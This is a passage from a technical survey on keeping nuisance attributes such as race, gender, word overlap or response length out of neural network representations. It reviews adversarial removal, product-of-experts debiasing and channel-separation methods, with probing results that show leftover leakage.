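*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the best-known test of the gap between adversary and attacker. Elazar and Goldberg trained a recurrent network on tweets to predict either whether a tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative ("sentiment") or whether the tweet had mentioned another user ("mention"). The nuisances were the tweet author's race, gender and age, each with two values. They used race labels inferred from location and wording, so dialect stood in for race. They balanced the data so that each nuisance was unrelated to the task and a random guess would be right half the time.

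After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 epochs, and the attacker with 56.0%. The test used about 10,000 tweets, which gives a sampling error of roughly one percentage point either way, so chance can't explain the difference. Capacity can't explain it either, because the two networks were the same size. On another 166,000 tweets the encoder had never seen, the attacker reached 59.7%.

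The table gives the attacker's accuracy for each combination, with no adversary, with one, and with five that started from different random weights.

| Task and nuisance | No adversary | One adversary | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | not reported |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

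A single adversary thus removed between 16% and 59% of the attacker's advantage over chance. Task accuracy fell slightly on sentiment, from 67.4% to 64.7%, and was essentially unchanged on mentions, with race as the nuisance. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that adversarial training is effective at reducing leakage but that the adversary's own score cannot be trusted.

They then tried to strengthen the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 gave no improvement for race in the sentiment task. For gender, 8,000 units reduced the attacker's accuracy to 55.4%. For age, 500 units reduced it to 54.3%, but 5,000 left it at 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary. Raising λ also had inconsistent effects. A value of 1.5 reduced the attacker's accuracy for gender to 54.9%, while a value of 3 raised it for race to 60.2%, and at 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy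 fell to chance. Using five adversaries gave the most consistent improvement, although sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten the model could not learn the task.

No setting worked best everywhere, and none stopped the leakage. The lowest scores also make the method look slightly better than it is, because a setting chosen as the best of many on one set of tweets will usually do somewhat worse on another.

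Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the leakage came from overfitting, with the encoder hiding race in its training tweets but not in new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. For race in the sentiment task, these attackers reached 62.2%, so the encoder had not fully hidden race even in its training tweets. Rare words, whose embeddings get few updates during training, seem to explain part of the leakage. Tweets whose authors' race the attackers consistently identified contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Most of the leakage, however, came from the recurrent layer. The attacker reached 67.8% when that layer came from a leaky model and the word embeddings came from a better-guarded one, but 59.3% with the reverse combination.

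### Later tests

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They trained eight methods at eleven strengths of the fairness penalty on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, a dataset of people who had been arrested. For the attacker, they used automated machine learning, which searches over many types of classifier and their settings. In all, they fitted about 225,000 models and ran the automated search 110,000 times.

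With gradient reversal, as with some other methods, the attacker recovered the nuisance well above chance at many or all strengths. On COMPAS, the gradient-reversal model's decisions became largely fair by the usual measures at high strengths, yet its representation still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this can happen because, when the nuisance and the label are correlated, a classifier that merely gets worse at its task will also treat the groups more equally. But the attacker's performance approached chance at high strengths for methods that add random noise to h or round its entries to a few values.

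They explain this pattern with a theorem. If a network contains no randomness and maps distinct inputs to distinct representations, then I(A; h) = I(A; x), however long it trains against an adversary. They get the one-to-one mapping from activation functions such as tanh, which never give two inputs the same output. That isn't quite sufficient, because a weight matrix of zeros would still map every input to the same h. But with a finite dataset and ordinary weights, two different inputs will almost never produce the same h. The theorem also assumes infinite numerical precision and does not cover ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. However, a ReLU version of the gradient-reversal model did not consistently remove the nuisance either.

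The theorem is consistent with the reductions that Elazar and Goldberg measured, because it concerns mutual information, while an attacker's score reflects usable information. An encoder can keep every input distinct and still bring two groups so close together that practical classifiers struggle to separate them. This reduces leakage, but only to attackers about as strong as those already tried.

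Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same gap in a very different kind of data. Their model predicts a mouse's age from the activity of its genes, and the nuisances are the mouse's sex, the tissue sampled, the measuring platform and the source study. To make the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and the correlation between its predictions and the true attributes fell.

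A logistic regression trained afterwards on the frozen representation still recovered a considerable amount about the attributes. This probe was much simpler than the adversary, a deep network with a separate branch for each attribute, so a lack of capacity can't explain the adversary's failure. Paul and colleagues note that some leakage is expected if an attribute correlates with age. They also report that the probe's accuracy mostly fell as the weight on the adversary increased, though not at every step. In their results, the model's average error usually varied less between datasets with the adversary than without it.

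The most favourable recent result is in *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026). Liu, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays, with the patient's recorded race as the nuisance. They applied gradient reversal to the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, a vector that a hospital's software might store for later use. On a test set balanced between five groups, where chance is 20%, the accuracy of newly trained probes on that vector fell towards chance, and the summaries remained about as good.

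Because leakage rose and fell during training, Liu and colleagues trained separate logistic probes on validation data and chose among the versions of the model that leaked least, rather than relying on the adversary to decide when to stop. They also probed the average of the activations over the whole prompt, which the adversary had not seen, and race was still substantially easier to recover there. The model can draw on activations throughout the prompt as it writes, so failing to recover race from the last token's vector does not show that the summary is independent of race. Developers who use gradient reversal need to apply it to every vector they intend to keep and test each one with attackers that were not used in training.

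## Bias-only models and the product of experts

The product of experts acts on the prediction, whereas adversarial training acts on the representation h. Developers train a bias-only model to predict the task label Y from the nuisance alone. They add its log-probabilities to the main model's during training, then drop the bias-only model at test time. Duplicating the bias-only model's predictions in the main model does little to reduce the training loss, but nothing in the loss prevents h from encoding the nuisance.

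Clark and colleagues proposed the method in 2019, at the same time as He, Zha and Wang did in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. Both groups were concerned with nuisances that a model cannot simply ignore. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, a model has to use shared words and words like "not", because they affect the meaning. He and colleagues argue that the problem is how such features relate to the label in the training data, and that the features themselves are not biased.

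### The training loss

Most of the experiments use MNLI, a set of about 433,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the pairs often negated the first sentence to produce a contradiction, so "not" is a good predictor of "contradiction" in this dataset.

Let p_b(y) be the probability that the frozen bias-only model gives to label y, and p_m(y) the main model's probability. Training multiplies the two, rescales the products to sum to one, and applies the usual loss to the result:

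p̂(y) = p_b(y) p_m(y) / Σₖ p_b(k) p_m(k)

loss = −log p̂(Y)

With two labels, combining the models means multiplying their odds. Suppose the nuisance alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for "yes", and all the evidence together gives 19 to 1. The main model then only needs to supply odds of 19/9, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.68. If all the evidence together instead gives 4 to 1 for "no", the main model must also offset the bias-only model's 9 to 1 for "yes", so it needs to supply 36 to 1 for "no", a probability of 0.97.

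The gradients shift in emphasis in the same way. With two labels, the derivative of the loss with respect to the main model's log-odds for the correct label is p̂(Y) − 1. If the main model starts at even odds, this derivative is −0.5 when the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5, −0.1 when it assigns 0.9, and −0.9 when it assigns 0.1. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the nuisance is misleading.

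The two-headed reward model also adds log-odds, but the split between its heads is arbitrary because both take all of h as input. If developers first train a bias-only model whose only input is the nuisance, and then freeze it, its contribution to the prediction is fixed.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at once, but stop the bias-only model's own loss from changing any layers that the two share. They also propose an alternative called debiased focal loss:

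loss = −(1 − p_b(Y))^γ log p_m(Y)

The factor in front weights each example. With γ = 2, the value used throughout the paper, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the bias-only model assigns its correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.81 if that probability is 0.1.

For a given input, the expected loss is lowest when p_m(y) is proportional to P(y | x)(1 − p_b(y))^γ. With two labels, 1 − p_b(y) is the bias-only model's probability for the other label, so the main model's ideal log-odds are the log-odds given the full evidence minus γ times the bias-only model's log-odds. At γ = 1, this is the same target as for the product of experts. At γ = 2, the main model's ideal odds in the first example become 19/81, a probability of 0.19, even though the label is more likely than not given either the nuisance alone or the full evidence.

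### Sources of the bias-only model

The first bias-only models used features that researchers chose by hand. For word overlap, Clark et al. used a linear classifier with five inputs, including the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first. He et al. tried three models. One used only the second sentence and was right on 52.5% of MNLI pairs, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. Another treated both sentences as unordered bags of words and reached 66.1%, but He et al. caution that part of this accuracy is legitimate, because a bag of words conveys some meaning.

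Hand-made features require developers to know the nuisance in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a very small language model, which the researchers expected to learn the easy patterns first because of its limited capacity. Their TinyBERT has 4 million parameters, against 110 million for the main model, and scored 67% on MNLI. They examined 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. It had answered "contradiction" for 46% of the pairs, and nearly all of these had a negative word in the second sentence. It had answered "follows" for 51%, and most of these had high word overlap.

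A third option, from Utama and colleagues (2020), is to train a full-sized model on only about 2,000 examples. *DBR* (2025) combines hand-made and automatic approaches by giving a one-layer network the words in each example that look most like shortcuts and training it on 1,000 to 3,000 examples. Automatic methods save work, but a weak model may also learn easy patterns that are valid, which makes the main model less likely to learn them.

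The usual test of these methods is HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. In half of the pairs, the second sentence does not follow from the first. On that half, Sanh and colleagues raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% with the product of experts. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Adding the ordinary loss back raised MNLI accuracy to 83.3%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow dropped to 41.4%.

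### What the best main model computes

Split the input into the nuisance b and everything else, c, and take a task with two labels. The combined loss is lowest when p̂ equals the true probability of the label given b and c. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds are

log [P(Y=1 | b, c) / P(Y=0 | b, c)] = log [P(Y=1 | b) / P(Y=0 | b)] + log [p(c | b, Y=1) / p(c | b, Y=0)]

A perfect bias-only model supplies exactly the first term on the right. The main model's best log-odds are therefore the second:

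m*(b, c) = log [p(c | b, Y=1) / p(c | b, Y=0)]

If b and c are independent given Y, then p(c | b, Y) = p(c | Y). The main model's output then satisfies conditional independence, though generally not marginal independence. Clark et al. and He et al. both justify the method by assuming that b and c are independent given Y.

Without the assumption, the ratio generally changes with b and the best main model has to use the nuisance, unless b is related only to parts of c that add nothing about the label. Word overlap is a likely example. "The man hit a dog" and "The dog hit a man" contain the same words, and only their order shows that one doesn't follow from the other. Word order is much less informative when the two sentences have no words in common, so how much weight a model should give to word order depends on the overlap.

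Clark and colleagues built a dataset to show what happens when the assumption fails. They added a token to the start of the second sentence of each MNLI pair. In 80% of pairs, the token indicated the correct label with 90% probability, and in the other 20% it was random. A marker at the end of the sentence identified the kind of pair. The main model received this marker, but the bias-only model received only the first token. Because that token is correct about 79% of the time over the whole dataset, the bias-only model assigns its label a high probability even when the token is random. To correct for this, a main model with no other evidence would have to give that label a probability of only 6%, when the unbiased figure is 33%.

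The trained main model, which also received the sentences as input, gave that label 22.5% on average. Clark and colleagues found that it had learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected contribution from its own output, so it was still using the nuisance, but in the opposite direction. The method did help. When they made every token random at test time, the main model's accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% after ordinary training and 78.9% for a model trained on random tokens.

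They also let the main model scale the bias-only model's log-probabilities by a learned factor g(x). On the same dataset, this raised accuracy to 75.8% and removed the overcorrection. But on a reading-comprehension task, training pushed g(x) close to zero, which effectively switched off the bias-only model, and the main model did no better than an ordinary one. Adding a penalty that kept the bias-only model active solved this, but they had to choose the penalty's strength using the test set.

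An inaccurate bias-only model also causes overcorrection. If the true odds given the nuisance are 9 to 1 but the bias-only model gives 99 to 1, the main model in the first example has to supply odds of 19 to 99, a probability of 0.16. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove that once this error passes a threshold, the main model's performance declines as the error grows. They found that existing bias-only models gave unreliable probabilities on MNLI and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. Correcting those probabilities before training the main model improved its accuracy on test sets where the nuisance is misleading.

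### Mendelson and Belinkov's probes

All of these results concern the main model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov examined its representation with a linear probe and measured compression, which is higher when the probe can recover the nuisance more easily. They probed sentence pairs for word overlap, for whether the overlapping words come in the same order (subsequence), and for whether the second sentence contains any of 27 negative words.

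They trained BERT on MNLI, on SNLI (a similar dataset based on image captions) and on FEVER. Besides the product of experts and debiased focal loss, they tested confidence regularisation, which trains the main model to match an ordinary model's predictions after making them less confident on examples that the bias-only model predicts well. They trained each model with five random seeds and probed the vector that is the input to BERT's final classification layer.

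The table gives their results for overlap on MNLI. The last column is accuracy on HANS pairs that have full overlap but whose second sentence does not follow from the first. "Joint" means they trained the two models together.

| Training method | Bias-only model | Compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
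| Debiased focal loss, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT on a data subset | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT on a data subset | 4.1 | 57.1% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, joint | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, joint | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0% |

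Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary model and made overlap easier to recover. The smallest increase in compression, from 3.2 to 3.6, is not much larger than the variation between seeds, but the increase to 4.9 far exceeds it. Subsequence followed the same pattern, with compression rising from 3.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7. Mendelson and Belinkov saw the same trends when they took all the probing examples from a single label, so the increase doesn't come only from the probe recognising the label.

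They also make the stronger claim that the more a method debiases a model's predictions, the more of the nuisance the representation encodes. They correlated the gain in robustness with the gain in compression across models, once for each combination of property and dataset. Six of the seven correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26. But each was calculated from only six to eight models, and none differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. They found better support by varying a single method. When they raised γ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, the compression of overlap and subsequence on MNLI rose too.

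There were exceptions on SNLI, where compression for overlap was 4.6 after ordinary training but 4.2 with confidence regularisation and 4.1 with one version of debiased focal loss. Both models still improved on HANS. For negative words on FEVER, compression rose only slightly, from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On MNLI, negative words became easier to recover even in some models whose accuracy on difficult examples had not improved, which accounts for the negative correlation.

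### Why extractability rises

The loss depends on h only through the main model's prediction, which explains why the nuisance stays in h but not why it becomes easier to find. One possible reason is that the main model has to cancel the bias-only model's contribution, and must represent the nuisance to do so. A larger γ requires more cancellation, which fits the results of varying γ.

Another possible reason is the emphasis on difficult examples. Many of these are pairs with full overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, and a model can classify them better by recognising the overlap and then checking the word order. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test these explanations against each other. They also probed for nine properties, such as verb tense and sentence structure, to check whether debiased models encode more about language in general. Most differences from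 the ordinary model were within the variation between seeds, so the increase seems fairly specific to the nuisance.

Mendelson and Belinkov write that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait". For instance, a model that handles negation well might also make it easy to tell whether a sentence contains a negative word. If the aim is only to stop the main model's answers from relying on a misleading correlation, the contents of h matter less than how the final layer uses them.

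The contents of a representation matter more if someone reuses it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained models to predict people's occupations from their biographies, with gender as the nuisance. They debiased the models by changing the training data rather than by using a bias-only model. They then froze the representation and retrained the final layer on the original data.

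One of their measures of bias is the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and the gap in accuracy between women and men. It was 0.76 after ordinary training and 0.32 when they discarded examples until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men. Retraining the balanced model's final layer raised it back to 0.70. This rebound could be foreseen from compression, which was 3.57 for the balanced model and 4.12 for the ordinary one, not a significant difference. Removing names and gendered words from the biographies lowered compression to 1.70. It reduced the correlation only to 0.70, and retraining left that nearly unchanged at 0.71.

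Unlike Mendelson and Belinkov, Orgad and colleagues found that some of their methods lowered extractability while others raised it. They leave the reason open. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, also report mixed results for gender. Pretraining BERT-large on text with swapped gender terms cut compression in its last layer from 23.1 to 12.0, whereas applying extra dropout to an already trained BERT-base raised it from 23.5 to 24.6. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested the product of experts.

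### Methods that act on the representation as well

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the overlap measurement on MNLI and found the same increase in compression, from 3.29 after ordinary training to 3.68 with the product of experts and 4.34 with confidence regularisation. The paper then added a loss that acts directly on h. This loss pulls each training example's h towards those of examples that have the same label but look different to the bias-only model, and pushes it away from those of examples that have a different label but look similar to that model.

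Their method lowered compression to 2.79 and raised accuracy on all of HANS from 61.2% to 68.3%, slightly above the 67.3% they measured for the product of experts. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.2%, while the product of experts reduced it to 81.6%. A model can therefore become more robust on HANS without the nuisance becoming more extractable. But a linear probe could still detect overlap from h with 85% accuracy, compared with 89% after ordinary training, so the method did not remove it.

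Differences of a point or two on HANS should be treated with caution. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran several published methods with six seeds each and got results far from those reported. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reported a gain of up to 7.4 points on HANS. In the rerun, their debiased focal loss gained 3.3 points and their product of experts 0.8, with standard deviations of two to three points. Modarressi and colleagues propose applying the product of experts mainly to examples on which the two models rely on the same words. This method matched the best rerun method on HANS and lost less accuracy on MNLI, but they did not probe the representation.

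The probing results in this literature come mainly from BERT and similar encoders, which are small by current standards. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) found that larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-235B, are still misled by sentence pairs that each combine three or five known biases. Its tests measure the models' answers, so they don't show whether training a model of that size with a bias-only model would also make the nuisance easier to recover.

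## Separate channels and orthogonality constraints

A product of experts gives the nuisance A its own model, but nothing keeps A out of the main model's representation h. Another family of methods splits h into a kept channel k, which is the only input to the task head, and a discarded channel d, which is meant to absorb A. A penalty discourages the two channels from overlapping. Most of these penalties restrict how k relates to d, which does not necessarily restrict how k relates to A.

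### Penalties on overlap

In the Domain Separation Networks of Bousmalis and colleagues, the shared encoder produces k and each image source's private encoder produces d. Only one of the two sources has task labels. A decoder reconstructs the image from the sum k + d. The total loss is

L = L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity

where α, β and γ are weights. The difference loss penalises overlap. For the images x from one source, it is

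L_difference = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Σₓ kᵢ(x) dⱼ(x))²

If every entry averages zero across the images, the inner sum is the number of images times the covariance of kᵢ and dⱼ. The loss is then zero exactly when every entry of k is uncorrelated with every entry of d. Without this centring, the loss can be zero even when two entries are perfectly correlated. For example, if kᵢ is 1 for half the images and 0 for the rest, and dⱼ is the reverse, all the products are zero although each entry determines the other.

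The difference loss is computed within each source separately, so it is poorly suited to removing information about the source. Suppose one entry of k is 1 for every image from the first source and −1 for every image from the second. Centring within each source sets this entry to zero for every image, so it has no effect on the loss. The similarity loss is meant to remove it, using either gradient reversal or the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. In the test on digits blended into photographs, gradient reversal alone gave 77.4% accuracy and the full design gave 83.2%. The private encoders, the reconstruction and the difference loss may all have contributed to that gain. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) warns that the orthogonality constraint may not be strong enough to remove redundancy.

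Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, replace the penalty with a projection, in a method called HEX. Their nuisance is image texture. A texture branch counts how often pairs of pixel values occur side by side, and a main branch processes the whole image. The final layer produces class scores F_A from both branches, F_G from the texture branch alone and F_P from the main branch alone. Each is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. Training uses

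F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ) F_A

which is what remains of F_A after a linear regression on F_G. At test time, the model uses F_P instead.

If the final layer is linear, F_A equals F_P + F_G, apart from an intercept. The projection removes F_G and any multiple of it that the main branch has added to F_P, so replacing F_P with F_P + F_G M, for any matrix M, leaves F_L and the training loss unchanged. The main branch can therefore contain a copy of the texture scores without raising the training loss, and that copy is still in F_P at test time.

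The texture branch worked as intended. A simple classifier using its features identified which of four datasets a digit came from with 73.8% accuracy (chance is 25%), but identified the digit itself with only 16.1% accuracy (chance is 10%). On photographs of office objects, HEX raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% in one test but lowered it from 40.5% to 34.3% and from 40.0% to 37.8% in two others. Wang and colleagues point out that the training and test photographs in those two tests had similar backgrounds, so a model that ignored backgrounds would be at a disadvantage. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the accuracies.

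### Orthogonal weights, uncorrelated outputs and independence

The word "orthogonality" covers several different constraints in this literature. Take two linear heads on the same representation, r₁ = w₁·h and r₂ = w₂·h, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of h and μ its mean. The heads have orthogonal weights if w₁·w₂ = 0. The covariance of their outputs is

Cov(r₁, r₂) = E[w₁ᵀ(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀw₂] = w₁ᵀΣw₂

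so the outputs are uncorrelated if w₁ᵀΣw₂ = 0. The two conditions agree for every pair of heads only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

Suppose the first entry of h measures how detailed a response is and the second measures its length. Both have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The table compares three pairs of heads.

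| Kept head w₁ | Discarded head w₂ | w₁·w₂ | w₁ᵀΣw₂ | Correlation of kept output with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, −0.8) | (0, 1) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the weights are orthogonal but the outputs have a correlation of 0.8. The output of a head (a, b) is uncorrelated with that of (0, 1) when 0.8a + b = 0, so its weights must be a multiple of (1, −0.8), which is not orthogonal to (0, 1). The head (1, −0.8) subtracts the part of detail that length predicts, and its output still has a correlation of 0.6 with detail. The third pair satisfies both conditions, yet the kept output is almost a measure of length. Making two heads uncorrelated keeps the nuisance out of the kept output only if the discarded head tracks the nuisance closely.

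Orthogonal weights are an especially weak constraint when the encoder is trainable. The encoder can place any two outputs r₁ and r₂ that a network can compute, however strongly they correlate, in the first two entries of h. The heads (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) then reproduce them with orthogonal weights. A penalty on the weights, such as the one in the *ODIN* loss, may still influence which solution training finds, but it does not rule out any pair of distinct outputs.

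Independence is stricter than zero covariance, but it does not require orthogonal weights either. If h has a normal distribution, the output of (1, −0.8) is independent of length, although its weights are not orthogonal to those of the length head.

### Why the loss does not determine the split

Many of these designs add the two channels' outputs together. If the loss depends only on the sum r_K + r_D, then for any function g of the input,

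(r_K + g) + (r_D − g) = r_K + r_D

Moving g from the discarded head to the kept one doesn't change any prediction, so it doesn't change the loss. The two-headed reward model that divided its preference for length equally was one example. The reconstruction loss in Domain Separation Networks has the same freedom, because the decoder receives only the sum k + d.

Training the discarded head to correlate with length can still leave length dependence in the kept head. Correlation ignores scale, so the discarded head can output 0.1L instead of 2L with the same correlation, and the remaining 1.9L can move to the kept head. Penalizing the covariance between r_K and L prevents this, but a function such as L², which had zero covariance with L in the earlier example, can still move to the kept head.

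*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the channels separate until they reach a decoder does not prevent dependence either. Suppose a decoder reconstructs the input from z_H, the content that a model should keep, and z_L, the part that varies. If z_H is replaced with z_H + z_L² and the decoder first subtracts z_L², the reconstruction is identical, but the "invariant" channel now depends on z_L. For example, two inputs with the same content, z_H = 2, but with z_L equal to 1 and 2, now have the values 3 and 6 in that channel.

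Even requiring the channels to be independent of each other is not enough. Let quality q and the nuisance A be independent standard normal variables, and set

k = (q + A)/√2 and d = (q − A)/√2

The two channels have a covariance of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. Together they determine q and A exactly, so a decoder can reconstruct the input perfectly. Yet both channels have a correlation of 0.71 with the nuisance.

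*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result. Suppose data come from two or more independent hidden factors with a joint density. Then infinitely many invertible transformations of those factors preserve their joint distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. A generator that first undoes the transformation produces the same data. The data alone therefore can't determine whether a method has found the original factors or a mixture of them. Separating the factors requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

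Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods on seven image datasets. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a distribution over latent vectors, draws a random sample from it, and decodes the sample. The methods add penalties that either limit the information in the latent vector or push its entries toward independence. Random seeds and penalty strengths mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

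Stronger penalties generally made the entries of the random samples less dependent on one another. But users normally take the mean of each distribution as the representation, and the entries of the means generally became more dependent, except with a method that directly penalises the covariance of the means.

### What weak supervision restores

The impossibility result does not apply to methods that receive extra information about the factors. Hua and colleagues use pairs of inputs that share z_H but differ in z_L. The learner sees which inputs are paired, but not the value of either factor.

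Their argument has two steps. First, they assume that the hidden state z changes over time according to a particular Gaussian process. Earlier work shows that, under this assumption, an encoder trained to predict successive states recovers z up to a rotation or reflection, r = Qz with QᵀQ = I. This excludes nonlinear mixtures such as z_H + z_L², but a rotation can still mix the channels:

r_H = Q₁₁z_H + Q₁₂z_L

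r_L = Q₂₁z_H + Q₂₂z_L

Second, they require r_H to be the same for both members of every matched pair. Since z_H is the same for both, r_H differs between them by Q₁₂Δz_L, where Δz_L is their difference in z_L. If the pairs together vary z_L in every direction, this difference is zero for every pair only if Q₁₂ = 0. Because Q is orthogonal, Q₂₁ is then zero too.

The pairs have to vary everything the developers want to exclude. If a robot's camera position and lighting always change together in a fixed ratio, some combination of the two never changes, and the learner can't distinguish it from real content. To exclude response length, the ideal pairs would be answers that differ only in length, but these are hard to produce.

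In a simulation, Hua and colleagues applied three versions of the second step to the same frozen encoder. The size of Q₁₂ was 0.003 with true pairs, 0.33 without pairs, and 1.06 with randomly shuffled pairs. In all three cases, a linear map recovered about 99.8% of the variance in the full hidden state, so a measure of total information would not have shown the difference.

In another test, simulated robots had to push a cube after the camera had moved. They succeeded 71.5% of the time with r_H alone and 25.0% of the time with an encoder trained without matched pairs. Adding r_L back gave 75.3%, a difference within the variation between runs, so the benefit did not depend on discarding r_L.

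### Copies in both channels

Training d to predict the nuisance A can ensure that d contains A, but the network can also encode A in k. If d predicts A perfectly, the prediction loss is at its minimum whether or not k contains A too. Removing A from k requires a loss term that acts on k. A penalty on the overlap between d and k is such a term, but removing A from d lowers it just as well as removing A from k.

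Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, found a nearly perfect copy of the digit's identity in the style code of an autoencoder for handwritten digits. The content code is meant to identify the digit and the style code to hold everything else, so the digit is the nuisance for the style code. Grouping images by their content codes recovered the digits with 99.15% accuracy, but a linear probe also recovered them from the style code with 100% accuracy, against a chance level of 10%.

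The model's only constraint on the style code was that its overall distribution be standard normal. Bach and colleagues prove that no constraint of this kind can keep label information out of the code. For example, if the code is a single standard normal number and the label is its sign, the code satisfies the constraint exactly but still determines the label.

The decoder relied on the copy. When Bach and colleagues combined the content code of one digit with the style code of another, an independent classifier assigned 96.5% of the resulting images to the digit that supplied the style code. Matching the distribution of the style code separately for each digit lowered the probe's accuracy to 42.6%, and gradient reversal lowered it to 21%. Another version also penalised dependence between the two codes among images of the same digit. That dependence fell by more than half, but the probe's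 accuracy was still 40%. These comparisons come from single training runs, so small differences between the remedies mean little.

In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) probed both channels of two older designs. They generated pairs of images, each containing four patterned patches with random strengths. Patch 1 had the same strength in both images. The correlation between the strengths in the two images was 0.95 for patch 2 and 0.30 for patches 3 and 4. The task label depended on the strength of patch 2 and on the product of the strengths of patches 3 and 4.

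They trained a version of Domain Separation Networks and VCCA-private, a variational autoencoder with shared and private codes but no task head or explicit overlap penalty. The table shows the proportion of variance in each patch's strength that a linear probe explained, averaged over five training runs.

| Patch | Separation network, shared | Separation network, private | VCCA-private, shared | VCCA-private, private |
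|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.402 | 0.990 | 0.879 |
| 2 | 0.915 | 0.068 | 0.526 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.315 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0.157 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

VCCA-private stored patch 1 almost completely in both codes. The separation network divided patches 1 and 2 much more cleanly, but patch 3 was partly recoverable from both channels despite the difference loss. Although patch 1 was the same in both images, the network put it in the private channel, probably because the decoder needed it and the classifier did not. The channels' names therefore do not reliably describe their contents. Some figures varied widely between runs, and Tello Ayala and colleagues had adapted both designs to a purpose that neither was developed for.

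Throughout training, their own method projects out the directions in one image's representation that correlate strongly with the other image's representation. A linear probe explained 89.0% of the variance in patch 2 before the projection and 5.1% after it. A probe that could also use squares and products of the representation's entries still explained 81.8% after the projection.

Lower leakage between channels may not make the final output more reliable either. In *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, Pan (2026) trained a two-channel model to distinguish particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson from background events. The loss combined a task loss, an overlap penalty, and terms that routed information about distortions of the data into the nuisance channel. The AUC of a probe recovering the task label from that channel fell from 0.961 in an ordinary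 model to 0.593, while the task head's AUC stayed at 0.989.

This probe tests whether the discarded channel contains the task, and gives little evidence about whether the kept channel contains the nuisance. In a control run, the discarded channel barely contained the nuisance either. A probe on that channel identified which of five versions of the data an event came from with 24.7% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. The representation that Pan started from already held little of this information, since a probe on it reached only 23.8%.

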